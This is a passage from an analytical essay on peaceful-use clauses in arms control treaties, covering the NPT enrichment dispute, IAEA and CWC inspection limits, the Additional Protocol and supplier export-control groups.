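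Article III comes closer to settling the dispute. Its second paragraph allows states to export equipment for "the processing, use or production of special fissionable material" to non-nuclear-weapon states "for peaceful purposes" if the material is under safeguards. Under the IAEA's statute, that material includes enriched uranium, so the treaty's drafters must have thought that a non-nuclear-weapon state could produce enriched uranium peacefully. The Zangger Committee, which exporters had formed to interpret the paragraph, read it the same way in 1974, when it put isotope-separation equipment on its list of goods that require safeguards.

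The failed proposals for explicit fuel-cycle rights offer some support for the narrow reading. When Mexico asked for guaranteed access to the entire fuel cycle, British, Swedish and Burmese delegates said that making fuel was too close to making bombs ever to be peaceful, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. Those remarks matter, but the proposal that failed was for guaranteed access, and governments can refuse to promise each other enrichment technology without agreeing that nobody may build it.

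US testimony from the same period supports the opposite view. William Foster, who headed the US arms control agency, told the Senate that neither enriching uranium nor stockpiling fissionable material for a peaceful programme would violate Article II, provided that both were under safeguards. James Acton, a physicist who works on nuclear policy, found the statement in an old study of the negotiations and published it in Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008). Acton concedes that such testimony hardly settles the law. It is awkward mainly for the United States, which now denies that a right to enrich exists.

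Robert Zarate and Sokolski make a more ambitious argument, that the treaty does not protect an activity as peaceful if inspectors cannot safeguard it. Zarate, in a passage that Franceschini quotes, reads the NPT as prohibiting "unsafeguardable nuclear materials, technologies, and activities" in non-nuclear-weapon states. Sokolski argues that this would cover plants that make nuclear fuel, because safeguards must detect a diversion early enough for other governments to intervene, and material from such a plant may be in a bomb before anyone notices the loss. He points to weapons-usable material that operators in Japan and Britain could not account for.

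The practical worry about enrichment is sound, at least for large plants and for governments that obstruct inspectors. But the treaty is hard to read as a ban on enrichment plants, partly because its drafters did ban other objects regardless of purpose. Articles I and II cover nuclear weapons and "other nuclear explosive devices", so a non-nuclear-weapon state may not build a nuclear charge even to dig a canal. The drafters could have written the same rule for enrichment plants, but they wrote a safeguards article on the assumption that such plants could exist.

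Sokolski draws a different lesson from nuclear excavation. Article V promised non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of peaceful explosions, which states with nuclear weapons would carry out for them. No state ever applied, because cleaning up the radioactive debris would have cost more than the explosions saved over conventional ones, and India's test of a "peaceful" device in 1974 discredited the idea. The promise lapsed without an amendment, and Sokolski thinks the right to make fuel could lapse too if it proves dangerous and unprofitable. That is possible, but Article V lapsed because nobody wanted the explosions, whereas Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil have all built enrichment plants and other governments want them.

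Pandey correctly concludes that Article IV neither expressly recognises a right to enrich uranium nor prohibits enrichment. Articles III and IV together leave a state free to enrich if it accepts safeguards and is not making a bomb. This freedom is weaker than the right Iran claims, because it does not oblige other states to help.

### Whether others may stand in the way

Ford (2005) gave the fullest American statement on this point in *NPT Article IV*, a speech to that year's review conference. Ford acknowledged that the treaty does not address whether compliant states may develop the full fuel cycle, but took the words "fullest possible" to leave suppliers free to choose their customers. Ford also held that export controls, Nuclear Suppliers Group rules, interception of shipments, and sanctions for proliferation were all consistent with Article IV.

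The text of Article IV supports Ford's position on supply. In its working paper, Iran asks states to end every restriction on nuclear transfers to any party with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which Article IV does not require. Ford was also right that a state cannot invoke the article to defend itself after breaking the weapons ban, since the right exists only "in conformity with" that ban. Iran argues in its paper that no party should lose its rights because of "allegations of non-compliance". Both positions depend on who decides that a breach has occurred, which Article IV does not specify.

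In the speech, Ford also defended a plan that is harder to reconcile with the treaty. President Bush had proposed in 2004 that suppliers sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to states that already had full-scale, working plants. Other states would get reliable fuel at reasonable prices if they gave up making their own. Ford argued that compliant states would not face discrimination, and that more than 170 parties had already decided they did not need these technologies.

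Franceschini compares the plan to the NPT's own division of states by a cut-off date, with 2004 in place of 1967. The plan was probably lawful as a policy on sales, but a rule about who may own a plant would have conflicted with the treaty's words "without discrimination". Australia, Canada, South Africa, Jordan and Argentina were among the states that declined to give up the option of enrichment.

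Egypt objected to "artificial categories" of sensitive technology and responsible states, although it had little nuclear industry to protect and the principle it defended mainly helped Iran, its regional rival. Franceschini takes this as evidence that the Non-Aligned states want equal treatment at least as much as they want enrichment technology. A limit that exempts everyone who already has the technology is likely to meet the same resistance.

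### What the review conferences agreed

The parties have come closest to a common position at their review conferences. Iran's working paper cites the final documents of 1985, 2000 and 2010 for the principle that others should respect each country's choices in the peaceful use of nuclear energy and not jeopardise its cooperation agreements or fuel-cycle policies. Franceschini quotes the same language from the 2010 document.

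This wording, which the parties adopted by consensus, supports the broad reading, because "fuel-cycle policies" would be an odd phrase if the parties believed that most of them could not have a fuel cycle. But it does not recognise a right to enrich. It says only that states "should" respect a choice, and a supplier can do that while declining to sell anything. The documents allowed each side to say that its position had survived.

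According to Sokolski, the 2000 conference also tied the exercise of Article IV rights to Article III, as well as to Articles I and II. This filled a gap in the treaty's wording and made acceptance of safeguards part of the agreed reading. The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without a consensus document, so they did not add to that reading.

### Intent or capability

During the negotiations, governments argued about when a state begins to "manufacture" a nuclear weapon. They eventually accepted Foster's test, under which "facts indicating that the purpose of a particular activity" was to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show non-compliance. Building a prototype would count as manufacture, and so would making a component usable only in a bomb. Safeguards on an activity would help to allay suspicion but would not settle whether it complied with the treaty.

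So intent decides whether an activity is legal, and capability is only evidence of intent. Acton, having set out the test, considers peaceful intent impossible to determine in practice. Ford's speech was more hopeful and listed warning signs:

- undeclared facilities, or systematic efforts to deceive inspectors;
- purchases through front companies or with false documents;
- security beyond what a civilian plant would need;
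- repeated safeguards violations that look wilful;
- a programme that makes little sense for peaceful purposes and a great deal for weapons.

The last sign is the hardest to apply, because somebody has to judge what makes sense for another country. An enrichment plant in a state with two reactors may be a poor investment, but governments often make poor investments. Uranium enriched to 60 per cent is more suspicious because it has so few civilian uses. But Pandey describes Iran's move to that level as partly a protest and partly a negotiating tactic after the United States left the 2015 deal. If that is right, the purpose was neither to produce energy nor, at least at that stage, to build a weapon, and a test limited to those two purposes gives no clear answer.

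Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, proposes a test that is easier to measure. According to Dawn, he said that the legal criterion is the absence of diversion to military purposes, whatever the enrichment percentage. Inspectors can check this by weighing and sampling material. But a state could pass every check while building up a stock of nearly weapons-grade material, then use Article X to leave the treaty on three months' notice. In May 2025 Iranian lawmakers asserted a right to enrich up to 93 per cent, according to Iran International's *Enrichment to 93% is Iran's right under NPT, lawmakers tell UN watchdog* (2025), and a test based only on non-diversion would give that claim some support.

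A test based only on capability would be too restrictive. It would make the Dutch and German enrichment plants as unlawful as an Iranian one, a position no government holds.

Naval fuel falls into another gap in the NPT, which protects peaceful uses and bans nuclear explosives, because a submarine reactor is neither. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement has a procedure for removing naval fuel from inspection, under a heading that refers to "non-peaceful activities". Jonas and Braunstein (2018), in *What's Intent Got to Do with It?*, likewise conclude from the Vienna rules on treaty interpretation that naval reactor fuel falls outside "peaceful purposes". Iran's mission was wrong to describe enriching uranium for submarines as a protected peaceful use, though it could fairly have said that the treaty does not forbid it.

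### Settling the question by contract

The United States has used bilateral agreements to seek limits on enrichment and reprocessing that the treaty does not impose. American law requires a cooperation agreement, known as a 123 agreement, before major nuclear exports to another country. In its 2009 agreement, the United Arab Emirates committed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory. Franceschini reports that Jordan and Vietnam would not accept similar limits.

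The Emirates could make this promise without settling whether Article IV includes a right to enrich, because a state may decline to use a right that it has. A contract can also name enrichment, which the NPT does not mention. But the Emirates insisted on protection, and an agreed minute provides that their terms will be no less favourable than those the United States gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If another such state gets better terms, the Emirates may ask for consultations on amending the agreement.

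In July 2026, the US Energy Department announced a deal that could open the way to uranium enrichment in Saudi Arabia, while Washington was still pressing Iran to give up its enriched uranium (de Guzman, *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*, 2026). The text allows enrichment up to 20 per cent, possibly with American technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). Enrichment would first depend on a two-year joint study of whether it makes commercial sense. AGSI expected the agreement to enter into force in December 2026 (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). Two side letters that probably contain more about enrichment remain classified.

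The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) argues that the inspections are too weak for such a programme. Saudi Arabia need not accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and the substitute covers only sites where the two countries cooperate. The association also fears that other buyers will demand the same terms. The enrichment level is also open to criticism, because a plant that stops at 20 per cent has done about 92 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, though the risk also depends on how much material it keeps.

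South Korea has also moved closer to enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel with American consent. In 2011 its diplomats were asking for consent to reprocess, and the Obama administration was reluctant. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the United States said it supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, subject to American law and the existing cooperation agreement. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center has asked whether Washington's argument that enrichment "enables weaponization" applies only to Iran or also to Saudi Arabia and South Korea.

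An American lawyer could defend all these positions together. If no country has a right to enrich, the United States may help one, refuse another and pay a third to abstain. But enrichment works the same way in an allied country as in any other, and a state that receives permission from a supplier can lose it if relations worsen. A peaceful-uses clause is supposed to protect against this risk. Because the NPT left the status of enrichment undefined, the strongest supplier could decide country by country who may enrich.

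### Banning a purpose and leaving the rest alone

The biological and chemical treaties instead use the general purpose criterion, which defines the banned weapon partly by what its owner intends to do with the material. The BWC bans only those types and quantities of agents that lack a peaceful justification. The CWC treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

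Chlorine shows how the criterion works. Towns use it to disinfect water and factories use it to make plastics, and it does not appear in any of the CWC's schedules. The convention does not require a special licence to keep a tank of it beside a waterworks. If soldiers put it in a bomb, it becomes a chemical weapon. The criterion also covers poisons that have not yet been invented, without an amendment.

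Under this method, the protected activity is whatever the ban does not cover, so the drafter can define it in one line. The CWC's list of permitted purposes includes some military uses, which the NPT neither bans nor protects. Because the types and quantities held must also fit a permitted purpose, the owner has more to justify than under the NPT. A laboratory may keep a few grams of a nerve agent for testing gas masks, but it would struggle to justify a tonne. A similar rule for uranium would have required Iran to show an actual civilian need for its 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent. Under the NPT, other governments could only treat that stock as evidence of Iran's intentions.

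If a treaty defines its ban by purpose, somebody must verify purpose. An inspector can measure what is in a tank but has to infer what it is for from quantities, equipment, records and the owner's explanations. The CWC makes this manageable by using its schedules to decide which plants to declare and inspect, while the ban extends to every toxic chemical. The BWC also defines its ban by purpose but has no inspectors, so questions such as whether a fermenter holds too much of some bacterium usually don't reach anyone with the authority to answer them.

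### Purpose, list or limit

A drafter can define the protected activity by purpose, by a list, or by a measurable limit. A definition by purpose suits a technology that changes quickly and has mostly harmless users, because it protects new uses automatically and nobody can escape the ban by altering a design. It also suits a treaty with inspectors who can demand explanations. Without such inspectors, each government will judge its friends and its rivals by different standards, as governments have done with enrichment.

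A company or laboratory can most easily tell whether its work is protected if the treaty lists the protected activities. If the NPT had listed enrichment under safeguards as a peaceful use, the suppliers could have argued only about sales. But Mexico's failed amendment suggests that some states would not have signed a treaty with such a list. Lists also become outdated, and the NPT is almost impossible to amend. Sokolski notes that an amendment needs ratification by a majority of parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA's board, and even then does not bind a state that has not ratified it. A list should therefore go in an annex that the parties can change by a simpler procedure.

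Numerical limits are the easiest kind of restriction to check. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched to 3.67 per cent or 20 per cent without discussing motives with the operator. It is harder to choose a quantity that tracks the danger. Enrichment level alone is a poor measure, because about three-quarters of the work needed to reach weapons grade is complete at the level of reactor fuel. The 2015 deal therefore also capped Iran's stock at 300 kilograms of uranium gas, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. If enriched further from 3.67 per cent, that stock would yield less than 7 kilograms of weapons-grade material, well short of the amount needed for a bomb. A compute threshold for AI models would also need to be examined for how well it tracks the danger.

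These methods work better together than alone. The treaty could ban a purpose and use a limit to assign the burden of proof. Below the limit, an activity would count as peaceful unless an inspector had specific evidence against it, so a power company making fuel enriched to 4 per cent would not have to explain its purpose. Above the limit, the operator would have to show a civilian need for the type and quantity of material. For example, a government with a stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 per cent would have to name the reactor it was for.

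## Limiting the inspectors: nuclear safeguards and chemical inspections

A rule that makes operators justify their material gives inspectors more reason to ask questions, so operators will want to know the limits on those questions. The NPT restricts the purpose of safeguards and requires that they avoid hampering development, but these general limits don't specify which parts of a plant a manager must open to inspectors.

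The working rules are in the safeguards agreements that non-nuclear-weapon states sign with the IAEA. In 1971 the agency's board approved a model for these agreements, still known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Fischer, a former IAEA official who wrote a history of the agency, reports that 48 states took part in the drafting committee, which finished in eight months. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted inspectors to have extensive rights of access. The leading industrial states without nuclear weapons wanted a detailed technical method that inspectors would have to follow, and they largely got it.

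### The model safeguards agreement

Paragraph 2 of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) gives the agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that none of it goes into nuclear explosives. Under paragraph 4, the agency must design safeguards to avoid hampering development, to avoid "undue interference" in the running of plants, and to respect "prudent management practices". An operator would struggle to prove a breach of any of these requirements, and most of the protection comes from narrower rules later in the text.

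Several of those rules protect secrets. The agency may require only the minimum information it needs, and may share details about a plant only with the agency's own board and with staff who need them for their work. If a state regards a design as especially sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to study the drawings on the state's premises and leave them there. A state can also ask for a separate accounting boundary around a secret process step, so that inspectors can measure what goes in and comes out without watching the step.

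During routine inspections, inspectors may visit only "strategic points", which the IAEA and the state agree on in advance for each plant. The delegations of EURATOM, the European Community's nuclear body, won this rule and also confined safeguards to nuclear material, whereas the agency's earlier system had covered plant and equipment too. Fischer points out that the chosen points still had to include all those the agency needed for its task. Inspectors can therefore measure the uranium without having free access to the rest of the plant.

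A state may also reject any individual inspector, although the director general can refer repeated refusals to the board. In the 1960s, most countries with American reactors preferred American inspectors to IAEA inspectors, who might come from a hostile state. Inside a plant, inspectors may not operate equipment or give orders to staff.

Paragraphs 79 and 80 quantify the inspection effort. The unit for nuclear material is the effective kilogram, in which material counts for more the closer it is to weapons use. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the agency multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment, so a tonne at 4 per cent counts as 1.6 effective kilograms and a tonne at 90 per cent as 810. An inspector-day is up to eight hours' access for one person, and an inspector-year is 300 inspector-days.

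| Type of plant | Most routine inspection allowed per year | Usual notice |
|---|---|---|
| Any with up to 5 effective kilograms | One inspection | One week |
| Larger: reactors and sealed stores | 50 inspector-days for each | One week (24 hours for stores of plutonium or uranium above 5%) |
| Larger: other plants with plutonium or uranium above 5% | 30 × √E inspector-days, or 450 if that is more | 24 hours |
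| Larger: all others | 100 inspector-days, plus an amount that rises with E | One week |

E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater. Because the formula for sensitive plants uses the square root of E, four times as much plutonium allows only twice as much inspection. A plant with 400 kilograms of plutonium may receive up to 600 inspector-days a year, the work of two full-time inspectors, and one with 1,600 kilograms may receive up to 1,200.

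The agency must stay as far below these ceilings as effective verification permits. The ceilings can change if the state agrees and the board finds the change reasonable. The agency may make some of its routine visits without notice.

If the agency considers a state's information inadequate, it may seek a special inspection, which is not subject to the ceilings or limited to the strategic points. The state must agree to the extra access, but if the board decides that the matter is essential and urgent, it can call on the state to act without delay.

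Five EURATOM states and Japan would not ratify the NPT until they knew exactly what their own agreements would require. EURATOM's negotiators proposed that the IAEA only make spot checks on EURATOM's inspectors, but the IAEA refused. The two sides settled on parallel inspections, with substantially less IAEA effort than in comparable countries. In practice the effort was often greater. Fischer mentions a fuel plant in the European Union that received at least three times as much inspection as a similar one in Japan. The ceilings on inspection prevented extreme demands but still allowed much duplicated work. In 1992 the two agencies agreed to share tasks. IAEA inspection in the EURATOM states fell from about 3,000 inspector-days in 1991 to 1,200 in 1995, although plant closures explain about 700 days of the reduction.

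### The chemical treaty's limits

Article VI, paragraph 10 of the CWC requires the Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's staff, to "avoid undue intrusion" into permitted chemical activities. Paragraph 11 repeats the duty to avoid hampering development and applies it to the whole article. Paragraph 10 gives a state a more direct argument against an inspector who goes too far than the trade rules in Article XI do, because those rules bind only the parties.

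The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out its detailed rules in annexes, which have the same legal force as its articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production*. Under the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW may require only the information it needs, and its inspectors must work in the least intrusive way their task allows. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A special commission considers breaches that involve both a state and the OPCW. The OPCW is not liable for what its staff disclose, so a company that loses a valuable formula this way has no claim against it.

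Managed access lets the inspected side control what inspectors see. Staff may put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers, or ask inspectors to pick a random sample of buildings to inspect. They may also insist that chemical tests show only whether listed chemicals are present, which protects commercial recipes. In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance by other means.

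The treaty ties the amount of inspection to the danger of the chemicals. It sets no annual ceiling for the few facilities that make Schedule 1 chemicals, where frequency depends on risk. The other classes have fixed limits:

| Class of plant | Inspections per year | Longest visit | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | Two per site | 96 hours | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Two per site, within a national cap | 24 hours | 120 hours |
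| Other chemical production facilities | Two per site, within the same national cap | 24 hours | 120 hours |

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces the rules for the last class, which covers much of the ordinary chemical industry. A site falls into this class if it made more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals in the previous year. The threshold drops to 30 tonnes for a single chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, because nerve agents and mustard gas contain these elements. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt. Inspectors check that the site matches its declaration and, above all, that nobody there is making Schedule 1 chemicals. They need the state's agreement to see records, enter unrelated parts of the site or send a sample to an outside laboratory.

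Each year, a country can receive at most three inspections plus 5 per cent of the number of its declared sites in the last two classes, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 20 such sites can therefore receive four inspections, or one for every five sites, while a country with 1,000 can receive 20, or one for every 50. Relative to the number of sites, the formula limits inspections most in countries with large chemical industries, although the danger a plant poses does not depend on how many others the country has.

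As in the nuclear agreements, the limits do not apply to the exceptional procedure, which under the chemical convention is the challenge inspection. No party requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

### Did the limits help Iraq hide its programme?

Iraq accepted safeguards in 1972. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council found that it had been secretly working on three methods of enriching uranium and on a bomb design. The programme had gone "virtually undetected" during the IAEA's annual visits to Iraq's declared sites, according to a report for the US Congress by Kerr and Nikitin (2017).

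The limits on inspectors seem partly responsible for the failure to detect Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. At Tuwaitha, the nuclear research centre near Baghdad, inspectors regularly visited two reactors, their fuel stores and a small fuel plant. The centre had more than 80 other buildings, some of which housed work central to the weapons programme. These were closed to routine inspection because Iraq had not declared any nuclear material in them, under a rule that the industrial democracies had wanted in order to protect their own factories.

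Laura Rockwood, who worked on the legal side of safeguards at the IAEA from 1985 to 2013, disputes that the law was to blame. In *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, she argues that the agency's focus on declared sites was a practice its agreements never required. Paragraph 2 covers all nuclear material, declared or not, and the drafters rejected a proposal that inspections should be "concerned solely with the material reported upon by the state". Rockwood is defending an institution she served for decades, but the rejected proposal is good evidence for her argument.

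The IAEA could also have asked for a special inspection of the closed buildings. It had never used this power at an undeclared location, largely because it had no information about where to look. Before 1991, governments had been unwilling to share intelligence with international organisations for fear of exposing their sources. Hans Blix, then the agency's director general, told the board that finding secret programmes would take information about suspect sites, an unequivocal right to visit them at short notice, and the backing of the Security Council.

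Some of the agency's own choices also suited Iraq. It set the frequency of inspections by the amount of material in each plant. Iraq had enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb by the IAEA's rule of thumb, but kept it at two reactors, neither of which held that much. Inspectors therefore came twice a year, although Fischer calculates that the combined amount would have justified at least four visits. Four visits might still have missed the secret buildings, but they would have sooner exposed any attempt to carry out Iraq's later plan to turn the reactor fuel into a single bomb.

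The defence of the law is right about the text but overstates how well the system worked. An IAEA paper for the 1989 General Conference described the agency's inspection goals as mainly checking accounts, and the routine access rules encouraged that habit. Special inspections were difficult to use because demanding one could cause an international crisis, so an inspectorate would usually keep to routine visits. In February 1993 the board supported the agency's first demand for a special inspection at undeclared sites, two suspected waste stores in North Korea. Within weeks, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

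### New powers by new consent

After Iraq, the IAEA wanted routine access to more places, and a legal dispute opened over whether its existing agreements already allowed this. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces the dispute through the board's records.

In February 1995 the agency's secretariat put two readings of its powers to the board. If the agency had a duty to verify that a state had no undeclared material, it might also have whatever powers that duty required, or each power might have to be explicit. Spain leaned towards the broader reading, arguing that the proposed measures served the purpose of the agreements, so an interpretative declaration by the board or the General Conference might be enough. Egypt wanted a restrictive reading. Sudan, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries,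 noted that some of the measures needed additional authority, and France said for the European Union that these would require an explicit and voluntary commitment from each state.

The secretariat sided with the cautious governments, although the broader reading would have given it more power. It reasoned that the agency could not interpret the safeguards agreements alone because they were bilateral. Under paragraph 23 of the model agreement, both parties must consent to any amendment. The agency went ahead with the measures its agreements already allowed, and a committee spent 55 meetings negotiating a new legal instrument for the rest. The board approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol, on 15 May 1997.

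A state that accepts the protocol has to tell the agency much more about its nuclear activities. Inspectors may go beyond the strategic points in a plant, enter any building on a nuclear site, and visit factories that make parts for enrichment plants, even if the factories hold no uranium. These rules would have let inspectors into the other buildings at Tuwaitha.

The strongest resistance came from some European Union countries, where the IAEA had never found a secret weapons programme. They complained of risks to commercial information and of constitutional problems with inspecting private premises that contained no nuclear material. They also feared that only responsible states would sign, and that the nuclear-weapon states would escape the burden. The promise of peaceful use in Article IV of the NPT played little part in these objections.

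The objectors got the text changed so that, where the protocol reaches into private business, several articles require a state only to make "every reasonable effort" to meet a request. Plant operators can also protect sensitive areas through managed access, a method the secretariat had examined in the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. Because Germany and Japan wanted some parallel commitment from the nuclear-weapon states, those states had to tell the board which measures they would accept. The United States offered to accept the whole protocol except where its national security was involved. China and Russia offered much less, and their offers left out the new rights of access.

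The Additional Protocol is voluntary, so inspectors remain under the old limits in any country that refuses it. By October 2017, 148 countries had signed, according to Kerr and Nikitin. But inspectors most need the extra access in countries that have something to hide, and those governments have the most reason not to sign.

### The dispute over the state-level concept

The IAEA also changed its methods without asking for new consent. Before 1991 it had planned and judged inspections plant by plant. Under what it later called the state-level concept, it bases its inspections on everything it knows about a country's nuclear activities. For many countries this means fewer visits. In Rockwood's example, the agency can inspect a power reactor that uses ordinary fuel once a year rather than four times if it is satisfied that the country has no secret plant for extracting plutonium.

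The agency had applied such tailored plans for years before Russia challenged the concept in 2012. Other governments shared some of Russia's concerns. They feared that the agency would make political judgements about countries. They also asked what information it would use and why the secretariat could proceed without approval from the board or the General Conference. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), governments also asked whether the agency could manage so much data, and whether its investigation of Iran was a trial run for methods it meant to use elsewhere.

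It was odd for Russia to speak up for inspected states, since it is a nuclear-weapon state without a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Rockwood found its reasons unclear, and noted that it had supported the earlier reforms. But the complaint deserved an answer, because a government can see whether inspectors are treating it like its neighbours if the agency applies the same criteria to every reactor of a given type, while an inspection plan based on an assessment of the whole country is harder to check from outside.

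Some critics went further and denied that the agency could look for undeclared material at all without an Additional Protocol. Rockwood replies that the right comes from the original agreements and that the protocol only provides better tools for exercising it. The board supported that view in decisions on South Africa, Romania and North Korea between 1991 and 1993. The critics' reading would also return the agency to checking only declared material, the practice that had let Iraq hide its weapons programme.

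The secretariat produced a report in 2013 at the General Conference's request. The report did not satisfy the critics, so the secretariat held six technical meetings with member states and then issued a longer explanation, the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). In it, the secretariat promised that the concept would create no new rights or obligations, and that checking nuclear material in the field would remain at the core of safeguards. It also promised to consult each state on its plan and to use uniform procedures. The document listed the kinds of facts about a country that could affect its inspections, such as its technical capabilities and its cooperation with the agency.

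The board took note of the document, neither approving nor rejecting it. The agency kept its existing plans for 53 countries and intended to develop more. The objectors had obtained explanations and better procedures, but no veto. They had based their case on objectivity and the limits of the secretariat's authority, not on the right to peaceful use. The underlying dispute continued, and Hibbs (2020) wrote that Washington and Moscow had increasingly disagreed over nuclear verification for about a decade.

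### How many ordinary chemical plants to inspect

States have argued about how to divide chemical inspections among the classes of plant. Some of the other chemical production facilities can switch from one product to another, so the OPCW's secretariat and Western governments wanted to inspect more of them. India, China and other developing countries with large chemical industries replied that inspectors should concentrate on the plants that handle scheduled chemicals. They relied mainly on the treaty's ranking of chemicals by risk, and less on Article XI.

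The Verification Annex caps the number of inspections in each country but sets no worldwide total, which the parties decide through the OPCW's yearly programme and budget. Under the Annex, the secretariat must select plants at random, weighted by three factors: a fair geographical spread, what the secretariat knows about each plant, and proposals from the parties. The parties were supposed to agree on how to make these proposals in the treaty's third year, but they missed that date.

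Inspections of these plants increased from a few dozen a year in the early 2000s to more than a hundred by the end of the decade. The national caps left room for this increase, so the treaty did not have to be amended. The objecting states could slow the growth in budget negotiations, but to guarantee fewer inspections, they would have needed a lower cap in 1993.

### Figures, purpose and consent

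Iran has tried to use the peaceful-uses clause directly against inspection. *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026), from Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, argues that safeguards must not affect the right to a full national fuel cycle, and that any measure intended to hamper that right breaches the NPT. But the right exists only in conformity with the ban on weapons, so checking compliance with the ban cannot by itself violate the right. A state with a real grievance about inspections would do better to cite the access rules in its safeguards agreement.

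Numerical limits are the easiest of these rules to enforce. The manager of a chemical plant, for example, can tell without legal advice that a third routine inspection in one year is too many. But such limits restrict only the activity they measure. The nuclear ceilings apply to the days inspectors spend in plants, so they do not restrict the satellite images and other outside information that the IAEA has used increasingly since 1991. Drafters worried about surveillance should limit data collection as well as visits.

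A stated purpose limits the subjects an agency may investigate. Under paragraph 2, the IAEA may not use safeguards to study a plant's prices or labour relations. The paragraph protects much less against a more thorough search for hidden uranium, because that search serves the stated purpose. Rockwood's case for broad powers rests on the same paragraph that contains the words "exclusive purpose", and Spain's argument in 1995 also appealed to purpose. A treaty that limits inspectors by purpose therefore also needs a list of permitted methods.

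The requirement of fresh consent was the main restraint on the IAEA when it wanted new powers, and it also produced rules that industrial states were willing to accept. Its weakness is that a government can withhold consent indefinitely. Strict limits on routine inspection are safer if the agency can go beyond them when it has specific evidence, without the suspected state's agreement. The nuclear system provides only part of this. The board can demand a special inspection, but if the state still refuses, the board can do little more than cut off technical aid and report the refusal to the Security Council.

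## Dealing with export controls kept outside the treaty

A government can restrict its exports by changing its own licensing law, and it can urge other exporting states to do the same. It does not need other states' consent, whereas the IAEA had to persuade each state to let inspectors into more places. Exporting states have restricted exports this way in the nuclear, chemical and biological fields, and none of the three peaceful-uses clauses has stopped them.

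### Why exporters built their own controls

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had never joined the NPT, so the test did not violate it. Exporting countries could not easily respond through the treaty because France, one of the largest suppliers, had not joined either. Instead, seven governments, including France and the Soviet Union, met in London to agree on common conditions for nuclear sales. The IAEA published the resulting guidelines in 1978.

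The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew out of those meetings, and its rules now go well beyond the treaty's requirements. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, it added a list of dual-use equipment and made safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities a general condition of supply. In 2011 it adopted criteria for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, which normally require the buyer to have an Additional Protocol in force. Suppliers can therefore deny this technology to a state that refuses the protocol, even though the protocol is voluntary.

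The group's guidelines have no legal force, and members can make exceptions. In 2008 they exempted India, which had nuclear weapons and remained outside the NPT, so that they could sell it reactors and fuel. States that had given up such weapons in return for Article IV could fairly ask what they had gained.

The chemical controls also began with a scandal. UN investigators looking into chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war found that ingredients and equipment had come from several Western countries, according to *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025). Fifteen states and the European Commission founded the Australia Group in 1985 to coordinate their export controls. Its members are now 42 states and the European Union, with Australia as permanent chair, and it is the only main supplier group without Russia. It extended its work to biological weapons in 1991, and later to manufacturing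 equipment and terrorism.

Such a group can act quickly because it is informal. The Australia Group maintains five control lists and decides by consensus. Between meetings it has sometimes changed a list by circulating a proposal and treating silence as agreement. Amending a treaty with more than 180 parties would take years, and the states that the exporters distrust would take part in the decision.

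In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all UN members to maintain "appropriate effective" controls on exports and on goods in transit, mainly to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. It does not require states to adopt a supplier group's list or to refuse a particular sale, and it provides that its obligations do not alter the parties' rights under the NPT, the BWC and the CWC. A developing country can therefore no longer argue that export controls are illegitimate in themselves, though it can still argue that a particular restriction violates Article XI of the CWC.

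Resolution 1540 also spread the Australia Group's rules. Brockmann reports that most states that have introduced export controls since then use some version of the group's lists, in some cases by copying the EU's combined dual-use list. Many governments therefore enforce lists they had no part in writing.

### How a refusal works and spreads

The drug manufacturer that ordered a corrosion-resistant reactor vessel would encounter these controls through the seller. Ordinary drug factories use such vessels, but the Australia Group's equipment list covers those of more than 100 and less than 20,000 litres if the surfaces touching the chemicals are made of glass, titanium or certain other resistant materials. The seller therefore has to apply to its government for a licence, naming the buyer and the intended use.

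Officials then assess the risk. Under the group's guidelines, they should consider, among other things, intelligence about weapons programmes, whether the stated use makes sense, the role of any middlemen, and whether the buyer has diverted goods before. They may ask for a promise that the buyer will not re-export the vessel without permission. They can approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse. "Catch-all" rules also let them demand a licence for an unlisted product if they suspect it is meant for weapons.

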